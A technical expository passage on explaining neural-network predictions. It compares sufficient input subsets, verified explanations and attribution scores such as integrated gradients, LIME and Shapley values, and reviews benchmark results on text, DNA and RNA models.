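If x_1 stays at 0.7 and x_2 varies, h_1 lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and h_2 between 0.2 and 0.5. Adding these ranges puts A between 1.1 and 1.7, and subtracting the second from the first puts B between 0.4 and 1.0. The lowest possible A is above the highest possible B, so the explanation doesn't need x_2. If x_1 varies too, it can reach 0, where h_2 is 0 and the two classes tie. So x_1 has to stay, and the explanation is {x_1}.

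The intervals are wider than they need to be because the calculation treats h_1 and h_2 as if they could vary separately. With x_1 at 0.7, A always equals 1.4, because x_2 cancels out. Overlapping intervals are therefore inconclusive, and when they occur, Gomes and colleagues use an exact solver, giving it the intervals to make the problem easier.

A full search uses the one-pass deletion routine described earlier, with the verifier checking whether freeing a feature lets the class change. One pass is enough here because a subset that is sufficient over all values stays sufficient when features are added. If the decision holds for every value of a hidden feature, it also holds when that feature is fixed at its original value.

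A feature that the search keeps stays necessary. The search kept it because freeing it allowed a counterexample. Features freed later can still take their original values, so the same counterexample remains possible. Therefore, no smaller part of the final set is sufficient.

A fixed mask doesn't guarantee this, because adding a feature replaces its mask with its original value, and no earlier test covered that combination. In the earlier three-feature table, feature a alone scored 0.92, but a and b together scored 0.50. A single deletion pass on that table would return all three features, because masking any one of them loses the decision. Adding a feature can also lower the score under random filling, because fixing a feature at an unfavourable original value can lower the average.

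### Network sizes and running times

Checking one subset against a fixed mask takes a single run of the model. For a ReLU network, deciding whether any allowed values for the hidden features change the class is NP-complete, and a deletion pass requires solving this problem once for every feature. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, a 2026 paper on speeding up verifiers, points out that all these queries concern the same network and input and differ only in which features are fixed.

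Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, reduce the work by running most queries on a smaller network. Their abstraction step merges neurons that behave similarly and replaces the exact output with a range wide enough to contain the original network's output. If the predicted class stays the same throughout that range, the subset is also sufficient for the original network.

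If the proof fails on the smaller network, the method runs the counterexample on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature has to stay. Otherwise the merging caused the failure, so the method splits some neurons apart and repeats the check. The smaller network starts with 10 per cent of the neurons, and each of these refinement steps adds another 10 per cent, up to the full network if necessary.

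The table compares these methods with the earlier procedures that each group used as baselines. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. The times for Gomes and colleagues are their total for 20 images divided by 20, and the two groups used different computers.

| Source | Images and network | Change allowed in hidden pixels | Baseline, seconds per image | New method, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
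| Gomes and colleagues | Handwritten digits, 6 layers of 8 neurons | Full range | 459 | 126 |
| Bassan and colleagues | Handwritten digits, 7 hidden layers of 200 neurons | 0.01 | 208 | 122 |
| Bassan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 2 convolutional and 3 fully connected layers | 0.001 | 1,838 | 1,181 |
| Bassan and colleagues | Traffic signs, 2 convolutional and 2 fully connected layers | 0.01 | 23,504 | 10,235 |

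Guarantees over the full range were practical only for very small networks. For larger networks, the guarantees covered changes that a person would hardly see. Allowing larger changes also makes the explanation larger. On handwritten digits, the explanations found by Bassan and colleagues averaged 59 of the 784 pixels for changes of up to 0.007, 153 for changes of up to 0.010, and 219 for changes of up to 0.012.

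Bassan and colleagues also ran the sufficient input subsets method on the same kinds of images and checked how many of its subsets were provably sufficient by their own definition. The share was 22 per cent for digits, 6 per cent for traffic signs and zero for CIFAR-10. In their test, the hidden pixels stay within 0.01 or 0.001 of their original values, and a subset fails if any change within that range could change the class. The sufficient input subsets method instead replaces hidden features with a fixed mask, although their paper describes it as sampling them, so the test doesn't show whether the subsets are sufficient in the method's own sense. Bassan and colleagues describe their CIFAR-10 network as not very robust, so the failures there may reflect the network more than the subsets.

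Provable methods can be faster than sufficient input subsets. On handwritten digits, abstraction and refinement took 122 seconds per image, while sufficient input subsets took 323. A full backward sweep over 784 pixels takes 307,720 runs of the model. A deletion pass needs only 784 decisions, although each is much harder than a run of the model.

### The smallest explanation

A deletion pass finds a subset-minimal explanation, meaning that no smaller part of it is sufficient. As with a fixed mask, the result may not be the smallest sufficient subset. In an example from *FAME* (2026), a paper on faster formal explanations, neither feature can be removed from {x_2, x_3}, but {x_1} alone is also sufficient.

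Finding the smallest sufficient subset is NP-complete when a fixed mask replaces the hidden features. A stricter version asks for a small subset that preserves the decision whatever values the hidden features take. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) reports that this version is Σ₂ᵖ-hard for general networks, and most computer scientists believe Σ₂ᵖ lies above NP.

Even subset-minimality can be impractical to achieve. If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the search has to keep that feature, even if it is unnecessary. According to *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025), explanations with no superfluous features can be computed for networks with 20 to 60 ReLUs, but explanations for larger models, though sufficient, may contain extra features. The paper therefore defines a weaker kind of minimality that depends on what the chosen verifier can prove.

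Additive models avoid much of this difficulty. They pass each feature through its own small network and add up the results, so the worst value of one feature does not depend on the others. Suppose the total is 1.0 above the decision boundary, and the worst values of four features would lower it by 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. Freeing the last three lowers the total by at most 0.9, so fixing the first feature is enough. A deletion pass that starts by freeing the first feature cannot free any others, so it returns the other three, a set that is also subset-minimal but three times as large.

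*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2026) turns this into an algorithm. A verifier first bounds the worst drop for each feature separately, tightly enough to rank the features. A binary search then finds how many of the features with the largest drops must stay fixed, which takes about five checks of the whole model for 30 features. The table compares the results with two deletion passes, one that tries features in their listed order and one that starts with those that influence the output least. Each feature's network had hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 neurons.

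| Data | Features | Additive algorithm | Deletion, listed order | Deletion, least influential first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
| Credit | 20 | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO home-equity loans | 23 | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

The additive algorithm was slower than both deletion passes on the loan data, but its explanations were much smaller. The same paper shows that sampling often misses the worst case. When the researchers replaced each verifier query with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values, only 31 per cent of the explanations were sufficient on the credit data and 25 per cent on the loan data.

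An additive model of proteins would not need a verifier. Each position has only 20 possible amino acids, so one can try them all and record the worst, which takes 2,880 evaluations for a domain of 144 positions. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* points out more generally that enumeration can replace verification in additive models with discrete features. A profile without gaps is additive because its score is a sum over columns. The protein networks are not additive, since they can respond to combinations of distant positions. The worst amino acid at one position may therefore depend on what fills the others, so trying each position separately does not prove that a subset is sufficient.

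## How do sufficient subsets differ from saliency and attribution scores?

A sufficient subset is a group of features without individual scores. Most other methods for explaining a single decision give every feature an attribution score, which measures how much it contributed to the output. A saliency map is a picture of the input coloured by these scores. Scores make it easy to rank features, but one number per feature cannot show which features work together.

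### How the main methods compute a score

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂x_i, which one backward pass through the network gives for every feature. Each amino acid occupies 20 inputs, so its 20 derivatives have to be combined into one score. Carter and colleagues had the same problem with a related score for word embeddings, where each word has 100 numbers. They summed the absolute values, which gives one score per word but loses the sign.

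A gradient can be zero even for a feature that produced the whole output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would be 0 without x. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′ and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to x:

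(x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the path and 0 for the rest, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient computations.

Masking one feature at a time needs no gradients. The score for feature i is f(x) minus the output with only that feature masked. Biologists often substitute other amino acids at each position instead, which is called in-silico mutagenesis. For a domain of 144 positions, masking takes 144 runs, and trying all 19 substitutions at each position takes 2,736. The two methods can give very different results. In the made-up protein CGHC, masking the glycine at position 2 hardly affects the output, while replacing it with proline changes the decision.

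LIME also treats the model as a black box. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). It creates many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them, and fits a simple linear model to the results,

g(z) = w_0 + w_1 z_1 + … + w_p z_p,

where z_i is 1 if the copy keeps feature i and 0 if it does not. Copies closer to the original count for more, and the coefficient w_i is the score. Carter and colleagues deleted words to make the copies of beer reviews and replaced bases with N in DNA. Because the copies are random, the scores carry sampling error, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines in detail.

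Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Imagine revealing the features one by one and recording how much each raises the output when its turn comes. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where S runs over every set that leaves out feature i, and v(S) is the output when only the features in S are known. With a fixed mask, v(S) is f(x_S). The widely used SHAP software instead averages the output over random values for the hidden features.

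*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, showed that Shapley values are the only additive scores that meet three conditions. The scores must account for the whole output, a missing feature must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if a change in the model makes its contribution at least as large in every combination. But the theorem assumes that someone has already chosen v, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out. Shapley values therefore share with sufficient subsets the problem of what to put in place of hidden features. Calculating them exactly can require all 2^p sets, so software estimates them, for example by sampling combinations or fitting a weighted regression (*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) compares the options).

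### Scores for the five-feature example

The earlier example had the output

f = max(0.55 v_1 + 0.40 v_2, 0.50 v_3 + 0.42 v_4),

a threshold of 0.9, and two sufficient subsets, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. The table gives three kinds of score for it. For integrated gradients, each v_i rises smoothly from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Drop when masked alone | Integrated gradients | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.55 | 0.2875 |
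| 2 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.2075 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.2075 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Masking one feature barely changes the output, because the other group still gives an output of 0.92. Features 3 and 4 get the same score as feature 5, which has no effect on the output. If each group had given 0.95, all five scores would have been zero.

Integrated gradients assign the full 0.95 to features 1 and 2. Along the straight path, the sum of these two features is always slightly larger than that of features 3 and 4, so the gradient for features 3 and 4 is zero. The two top-ranked features form a sufficient subset, but a reader can't tell from the scores that a second one exists.

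Shapley values credit both groups because they average over the orders in which features can be added. If features 1 and 2 come first, they get 0.55 and 0.40, and the rest get nothing. If the order is 3, 4, 1, 2, then feature 3 gets 0.50, feature 4 gets 0.42, feature 1 gets nothing and feature 2 gets 0.03. The averages are correct, but they rank feature 1 first, then 3, then 2 and 4 tied. Features 1 and 3 together give an output of only 0.55, because each is half of a different sufficient subset. Adding features in order of score therefore takes three features to reach the threshold, one of which is unnecessary.

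Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree sharply even on simple functions. For min(x_1, x_2) with a baseline of zero and the input x_1 = 1, x_2 = 3, integrated gradients assign the whole output to x_1, the smaller value, while Shapley values assign half to each variable. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

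### Sufficient features and necessary features

A set of features is sufficient if the decision holds when all other features are masked, whereas a feature is necessary if the decision no longer holds when only that feature is masked. The table below shows the difference for two features, each 1 when visible and 0 when masked, with a threshold of 0.9. In the OR column, either feature is enough, and in the AND column, both are required.

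| | OR: min(1, x_1 + x_2) | AND: x_1 · x_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | {1} and {2} | {1, 2} |
| Necessary features | none | 1 and 2 |
| Gradient at the full input | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Drop when masked alone | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use an OR network of this kind to show that gradients and one-at-a-time masking miss redundant evidence. Their own method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, which gives each feature a score of 0.5. But integrated gradients and Shapley values give the same scores for AND, so these scores do not distinguish a model that requires both features from one where either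 is enough, whereas the number of sufficient subsets does.

Proteins likely contain redundant information. If a network can recognise a globin from 10 to 15 per cent of its positions, hiding any single position may change the network's output very little, so masking one position at a time could make important positions look unimportant.

Necessity also applies to sets. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines a set as sufficient if keeping it leaves the output within a tolerance ε of the original, and necessary if removing it brings the output within ε of the baseline, the output when no features are known. The paper averages over random values for the hidden features, but a fixed mask works the same way. In the five-feature example, {1, 2} is perfectly sufficient because it gives the full 0.95, but it is far from necessary because the output is still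 0.92 without it.

The paper proposes searching for a small set that does well on both sufficiency and necessity, by minimising α times the sufficiency gap plus (1 − α) times the necessity gap. For {1, 2}, the gaps are 0 and 0.92. For {1, 3}, they are 0.40 and 0.42. With equal weights, {1, 3} is the best pair, scoring 0.41 against 0.46 for {1, 2}, and {1, 2} is better only when α is above about 0.56. So features 1 and 3, which have the highest Shapley values, are a reasonable compromise between sufficiency and necessity, though they are not enough to fix the decision.

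But they are enough to undo it. The smallest sets that undo the decision when masked are {1, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 3} and {2, 4}, each with one feature from each sufficient subset. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) describe the same relation between abductive explanations and contrastive explanations, which are minimal sets of features that can change the decision if they are free to vary. Every contrastive explanation shares a feature with every abductive one, and a complete list of either kind determines the other. A SIS collection is usually incomplete because its subsets cannot overlap.

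Some explanation methods look for a small part of the input whose removal changes the decision. Carter and colleagues chose sufficiency instead, partly because such a search can find adversarial artefacts, which are changes that fool the network but mean little to a person. They also object that a part found this way depends on the rest of the input, which stays visible, whereas a sufficient subset supports the decision by itself. Keeping the rest visible can also be an advantage, because an input with one small piece hidden looks much more like the training data than one with 90 per cent hidden.

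Necessity and sufficiency can also be measured in degrees. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) measures how necessary a single feature value is by changing only that feature and counting how often the decision changes. To measure sufficiency, it fixes the feature and varies all the others. In the OR example, each feature would be fully sufficient and not at all necessary. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) connects these measures to Shapley values. Each term in the Shapley sum measures how sufficient feature i is, given a particular set S. The sum averages over these sets, so it loses the information about which S each term came from.

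### What a sufficient subset leaves out

Biologists who want to know how much each amino acid matters have good reason to prefer scores. Dickinson and Meyer (2022), in *Positional SHAP (PoSHAP) for Interpretation of machine learning models*, trained networks on peptides, short chains of 8 to 10 amino acids. One network predicted how strongly a peptide binds to certain MHC proteins, which display peptides to the immune system. PoSHAP computes SHAP values for many peptides and averages them by amino acid and position. The resulting chart shows how much each amino acid at each position raises or lowers the prediction.

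Dickinson and Meyer object that the sufficient input subsets method is "only amenable to classification models" and gives no contribution value for each input. Their results suggest a third objection, that the method can miss inputs that lower a prediction. For most of the MHC proteins they studied, an acidic amino acid at position 1 or 2 strongly lowered the predicted binding. A sufficient subset for strong binding would normally leave out that amino acid, because the subset contains the inputs that support the prediction.

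The first objection is too strong. Carter and colleagues used regression models for beer reviews, but a predicted rating becomes a decision once someone sets a threshold. For strongly negative reviews, they required the rating to stay at or below 0.45, which is equivalent to running the same search on −f with a threshold of −0.45. For each DNA dataset, they set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the network's predictions.

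But the subsets depend on the chosen thresholds. In the five-feature example, raising the threshold from 0.9 to 0.93 removes the second subset, and at 0.5 the search returns {1} and {3}. A user can repeat the search at several thresholds to see which features persist. This helps more with binding, where "strong enough" has a practical meaning, than with a peptide's collisional cross section, which Dickinson and Meyer also predicted. Collisional cross section reflects a peptide's size and shape in a gas, and no particular value of it counts as a decision.

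The order in which BackSelect masks the features also ranks them. Carter and colleagues shade the words in a subset by this order, with the last-masked words darkest. The drop in output as each feature is masked can also serve as its score. In the example, the drops are 0, 0, 0, 0.40 and 0.55 for features 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 0.95. These are the contributions for one order, whereas Shapley values average over all 120 orders. Using a single order keeps partners together, so feature 2 comes right after feature 1, but it also gives feature 3 a score of 0 even though that feature would be worth 0.50 alone. The masking order is a reasonable guide to importance within a subset but a poor one across subsets.

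The same record contains some of the evidence against the decision. The search tends to mask this evidence first, and masking it raises the output, so a user can look for rises early in the sweep. Early removal alone does not identify negative evidence, because features with no effect may also be removed early. The record makes the objection less serious, but signed scores show negative contributions much more directly.

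### How reliable are the scores?

Carter and colleagues criticized many gradient-based saliency methods for depending on how a network is built and how its inputs are scaled, as well as on the function it has learned. They cited *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* by Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), but the experiment in that paper shifted the inputs rather than rescaling them.

Kindermans and colleagues started with a network that classified handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They made a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, changing only the first-layer biases to cancel the shift. The two networks gave identical predictions, so their explanations should ideally match too. The plain gradients matched, but gradient times input gave different scores because it multiplies by the shifted pixel values. Integrated gradients differed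 with an all-zero baseline but matched with a black image as the baseline, because the black image's pixel values shift with the data. When the shift was a chequered box pattern instead, integrated gradients differed even with the black baseline, and the pattern appeared in the saliency map.

The criticism therefore applies mainly to methods with a baseline, and to the choice of baseline. Scaling can also affect plain gradients. For example, multiplying one input by 10 and dividing its first-layer weights by 10 leaves every prediction unchanged but reduces that input's gradient to a tenth of its value. Sufficient input subsets avoid both problems if the mask is the average value, because the average shifts and scales with the data. If the mask were fixed at zero, the objection to integrated gradients would apply to them too.

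The complaint about network design applies only to some methods. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input must have the same gradients, so gradients and integrated gradients do not depend on the implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues show that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass the output back layer by layer, can give different scores for two such networks. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists SHAP among the methods that give the same scores for both. Sufficient input subsets are also the same for both networks, because the search uses only their outputs.

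Other work tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) randomised either the network's parameters or the labels of its training data and checked whether the maps changed. Gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarse map from a late layer of the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass, failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. According to the later paper, these tests give no reason to prefer the plain gradient.

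*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more general result about methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and integrated gradients. Complete means that the scores add up to the output's change from the baseline, and linear means that a feature's score in an additive model depends only on that feature's own part. For model classes as rich as ordinary neural networks, these scores can do no better than random guessing at predicting how the output responds when a feature changes, because two models can have the same scores and respond in opposite ways. Increasing a feature with a positive score may not raise the output, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it.

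The theorem concerns the worst case over all models in the class, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They cite a clinical-trial study that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival. They advise defining the question precisely and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. The search for sufficient subsets does this for one question, whether a subset of the input fixes the decision when the rest is masked. It is no better than SHAP at determining what happens when a feature takes a new value.

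Létoffé and colleagues give a small example in which a feature that fixes the output gets a SHAP score of zero. A model has two binary features. If x_1 = 1, the output is 1 whatever x_2 is. If x_1 = 0, the output is −0.5 for x_2 = 0 and 1.5 for x_2 = 1. For the input (1, 1), fixing x_1 guarantees the output, so {1} is the only abductive explanation, but the SHAP score is 0 for x_1 and 0.25 for x_2. Revealing x_1 first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while revealing it second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These two changes cancel, so the zero is a correct average, but it does not mean that x_1 is unimportant.

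Estimation adds further errors. SHAP replaces hidden features with values from a background sample, and *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) notes that a different sample can produce a different explanation of the same prediction. In *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models* (2026), on average 47 per cent of the input features that SHAP marked as relevant could not affect the output, because all their connections to the network's hidden layer had zero weight. A sufficient input subset from the full search never contains such a feature, because if any member is masked, the remaining features no longer fix the decision.

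Some instability would remain even with perfect estimates. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models may rely on either one. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking can then be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Sufficient subsets are not rankings, but each is faithful to a single model, so retraining the network can change them too.

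Létoffé and colleagues proposed correcting Shapley values by basing them on sufficiency. They set the value v(S) of a feature set S to 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction and to 0 otherwise, so a feature scores zero exactly when it appears in no abductive explanation. They then compared their top five features with SHAP's, measuring overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on the small iris flower dataset, but 0.05 to 0.17 for boosted trees on larger tabular datasets and zero on handwritten digits.

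In the five-feature example, with a mask and a threshold of 0.9, the repaired score is 0.25 for each of features 1 to 4 and zero for feature 5, which correctly separates the features that matter from the one that does not. But the scores are the same if max is replaced with min, so that the decision needs all four features. Only the subsets show that feature 1 is paired with feature 2, and feature 3 with feature 4.

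## Which method does better when they are tested side by side?

Sufficient input subsets (SIS) did best in the comparison their inventors published, but did worse than Scrambler networks in a comparison published by the inventors of that method. Both groups scored the methods partly on what their own method was designed to achieve, so the most useful results are those that rest on an outside standard, such as binding patterns biologists already know. By such standards, SIS did better than attribution scores on DNA but worse than Scrambler networks on pairs of designed proteins.

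### Subsets from beer reviews

An attribution method ranks features but does not determine how many to keep, so Carter and colleagues turned the rankings into subsets in two ways. First, they ran FindSIS on each method's ranking, restoring features in order of score. This always produces a sufficient subset, so the methods differ only in the subset's length. Second, they kept only as many top-ranked features as the SIS for the same input contained and checked whether the output reached the threshold.

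The other methods tested were integrated gradients, LIME and masking one word at a time. The table gives the percentage of a beer review's words that each method needed to reach the threshold, for networks that predict ratings of aroma, appearance and palate (how the beer feels in the mouth).

| Method | Aroma: median | Aroma: maximum | Appearance: median | Appearance: maximum | Palate: median | Palate: maximum |
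|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | 3.9 | 17.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 2.4 | 13.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 | 89.7 | 3.7 | 89.3 | 3.2 | 56.1 |
| LIME | 7.2 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 98.2 | 3.0 | 57.0 |
| Single-word masking | 5.1 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 14.9 | 2.8 | 11.8 |

SIS had the lowest median subset length for every aspect, and all the differences were statistically significant. In a review of 200 words, the aroma medians come to about 8 words for SIS, 10 for single-word masking, 14 for LIME and 15 for integrated gradients. The advantage over single-word masking is small for the extra computation, since a full backward sweep over 200 words takes 20,100 runs of the network, compared with 200 for masking each word once. On palate, the longest subset from single-word masking was shorter than the longest SIS. This can happen because backward selection does not always find the smallest sufficient subset.

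Integrated gradients and LIME have very high maxima because the routine restores words in the order of a fixed list. If the decision needs a word near the bottom, the routine has to restore everything above it first. Backward selection avoids this by retesting the remaining words after each removal.

Some of the gap may also come from how Carter and colleagues set up the competing methods. Their integrated gradients scores ignored sign, so a word that was strong evidence against a good aroma could be restored early and lower the model's output. LIME computed its scores by deleting words, but the test replaced them with the average embedding. Single-word masking, which kept the sign and used the same mask as the test, came closest to SIS.

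When Carter and colleagues instead kept only as many top-ranked features from the other methods as the SIS contained, the model's output often fell well below the threshold of 0.85.

### Sentences chosen by people

Human annotators had marked the sentences describing each aspect of the beer in 994 of the reviews. Carter and colleagues treated these sentences as another explanation of the network's prediction. They masked everything else, ran the network, and subtracted the original prediction from the new one. A result near zero means the marked sentences were enough to roughly reproduce the original prediction, and a large negative result means the network had relied on other text.

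The results varied widely. In one review, the predicted aroma rating was 0.900 for the full text and almost the same for the marked sentences alone. In a short review of a brown ale, the rating fell from 0.928 for the full text to about 0.62 for the marked sentences. Carter and colleagues suggest that the network may have overfitted in that case, learning features that a person would not expect.

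The marked sentences tended to contain more of the SIS in reviews where they preserved the prediction better, with a correlation of 0.49. This is reassuring but expected, because marked sentences that contain a complete sufficient subset include words that are enough for the decision on their own, although other words in those sentences may lower the output. The correlation therefore mostly shows that two ways of running the same network agree.

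Annotators' selections are also a poor standard for ranking explanation methods. If the network relies on a remark about taste to predict aroma, a faithful explanation has to include that remark, even though the annotator did not mark it. Comparing explanations with annotations is better suited to finding reviews where the network uses different evidence than a reader would.

### Known binding motifs

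DNA offers a firmer standard for comparison because the JASPAR database records the short patterns of bases, called motifs, that many transcription factors prefer. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to DNA and help turn genes on or off. JASPAR stores each motif as a table of probabilities, with one row for each position and one column for each of the four bases.

Carter and colleagues trained a separate convolutional network on each of 422 datasets of DNA sequences. Each sequence was 101 bases long and labelled by whether a particular transcription factor had bound to it in an experiment. Because they set the threshold at the 90th percentile, they explained only the 10% of test sequences with the strongest predicted binding.

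They then measured how far each subset was from the known motif. The software filled the hidden positions with N and slid the motif along the subset to find the best match. At each aligned position it computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D = Σ_j R(j) log [R(j) / M(j)],

where j runs over the four bases, R is the subset's distribution and M is the motif's. A visible base has probability 1 in R, while N gives each base 0.25. The total distance is the sum over all positions, and a lower total means a better match.

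The table shows this calculation, using natural logarithms, for three made-up positions: one where the motif strongly prefers A, one where it weakly prefers A, and one outside the motif, where the software fills in 0.25 for each base.

| Content of the subset | Strong preference: A 0.85, others 0.05 | Weak preference: A 0.40, others 0.20 | Outside the motif: each 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.16 | 0.92 | 1.39 |
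| N (hidden) | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0 |
| C | 3.00 | 1.61 | 1.39 |

At the strong position, keeping the A is best, and keeping a C is much worse than hiding the position. Outside the motif, every visible base adds 1.39. At the weak position, even the preferred base scores worse than N. If the other three bases are equally likely, keeping the preferred base improves the score only when the motif gives it a probability of about 0.68 or more. Short subsets made up of the motif's most conserved bases therefore score well.

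Carter and colleagues took the median distance for each of the 422 datasets and compared the methods across them. SIS had lower distances than every other method tested (p ≤ 0.00001 for each comparison). The advantage was therefore consistent across datasets, but the p-values don't measure how large it was.

One rival method in the DNA test chose bases by adding up their integrated gradients scores instead of running the network on each subset. Integrated gradients has a completeness property, so in principle one could add bases until their scores account for enough output to reach the threshold. But subsets chosen without running the network on them, including these, often failed to reach it. A base's score is computed along a path on which all the other bases change too, so it may not equal what the base contributes when most of the sequence is hidden.

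### How circular are these tests?

The beer-review test counts how many words each method needs to keep the output above the threshold when the remaining words are replaced with a particular mask. This favors SIS, which searches for small subsets that meet that condition, while the other methods were designed to measure each word's contribution. Their longer subsets therefore don't show that their scores are wrong, but they do show that searching directly for a short sufficient subset works better than building one from a list of scores.

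The ranking reverses on another measure in the same study, in which Carter and colleagues recorded how much the prediction changed when they masked each chosen word alone. For aroma, the median change was 0.021 for words chosen by single-word masking and 0.011 for words in the SIS. They point out that single-word masking is bound to do better on this measure because it ranks words by the same quantity.

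The motif test answers much of the objection, because neither the search nor the network used JASPAR, and a subset could be short and sufficient without resembling the motif. The preference for short subsets gives SIS an advantage over methods that had to keep adding bases until they reached the threshold, but it cannot explain the advantage over methods whose subsets were cut to the same length.

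For the equal-length comparison, Carter and colleagues computed integrated gradients from a baseline of zeros, but the mask in the test was 0.25 for each base. This mismatch may have made integrated gradients less accurate. The test also assumes that an accurate network must rely on the motif, so if a network had learned some other regularity in the data, the most faithful explanation would score badly. The sequences with the strongest predicted binding, which usually had only one sufficient subset, are probably the easiest to explain, so the test is less informative about inputs with several weak or overlapping pieces of evidence.

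### Masks that keep and masks that destroy

*Interpreting Neural Networks for Biological Sequences by Learning Stochastic Masks* (Linder, La Fleur and colleagues, 2022) compares several methods, including SIS, with its own method, the Scrambler. A Scrambler is a neural network trained to explain another neural network. It gives each position in a sequence a score, which controls how often the original letter is kept when the software draws random versions of the sequence. If the four bases are equally common, the probability of keeping the original base is 0.25 at a score of 0 and 0.87 at a score of 3, and a very high score fixes the base.

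Training the Scrambler uses thousands of sequences and gradients from the network under study, so the method does not treat that network as a black box. An inclusion Scrambler learns to keep as little of the sequence as possible while preserving the prediction, and an occlusion Scrambler learns to randomise as little as possible while destroying the prediction.

Their example of the difference comes from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery. The machinery begins making protein at a start codon, the three letters AUG. An extra AUG further upstream can repress production of the protein, and when there are two extra AUGs, either may be enough to do so. In that case, mutating just one of them on the computer changes nothing, because the other still represses the protein. One-at-a-time mutation therefore wrongly suggests that neither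 matters. An inclusion mask needs to keep only one of the two to preserve the repression, while an occlusion mask has to randomise both to remove it.

The roles are reversed when features work only in combination. Some upstream start codons repress the protein only if a matching stop codon follows. An inclusion mask must then keep both codons, while an occlusion mask can remove the effect by randomising either one.

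SIS is an inclusion method, but it repeats its search. If a sequence has two upstream AUGs and the model predicts low protein production, SIS should find one AUG, set it aside, and then find the other. A basic inclusion Scrambler may report only one. Linder and colleagues address this by randomly excluding some positions during training, so that a user can later exclude the first answer and ask for another.

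### How SIS did against Scramblers

Linder and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. On handwritten 3s and 5s, they kept each method's highest-ranked pixels, replaced the rest at random and measured how much the prediction changed. They also did the reverse, replacing only the highest-ranked pixels. Scramblers beat every rival, including SIS, on both measures.

The second task used a network called APARENT, which predicts where a cell will cut a messenger RNA and add a tail to it. Scramblers again preserved the predictions best when only the top-ranked bases remained. But an inclusion Scrambler is trained to do this, so the circularity objection to the beer review results applies equally here. Most of the advantage disappeared when the researchers gave the selected bases to another network, which was trained on mouse data and had not been used to train the Scrambler. The correlation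 with that network's original predictions was 0.67 for the Scrambler, 0.66 for integrated gradients and 0.65 for DeepLIFT.

For the third task, the researchers inserted start and stop codons into RNA sequences, so they knew which letters the methods should find. Nearly all methods did well with one start and one stop. With more of them, the Scrambler often did much better than the others. SIS may have been at a disadvantage because it searched for features that keep the output high, while the inserted codons lower it. Linder and colleagues set the SIS threshold at the median prediction, or at 0.8 times the original prediction for sequences below the median. To find the codons, the search would need the sign reversed, and they don't mention doing this in their methods section.

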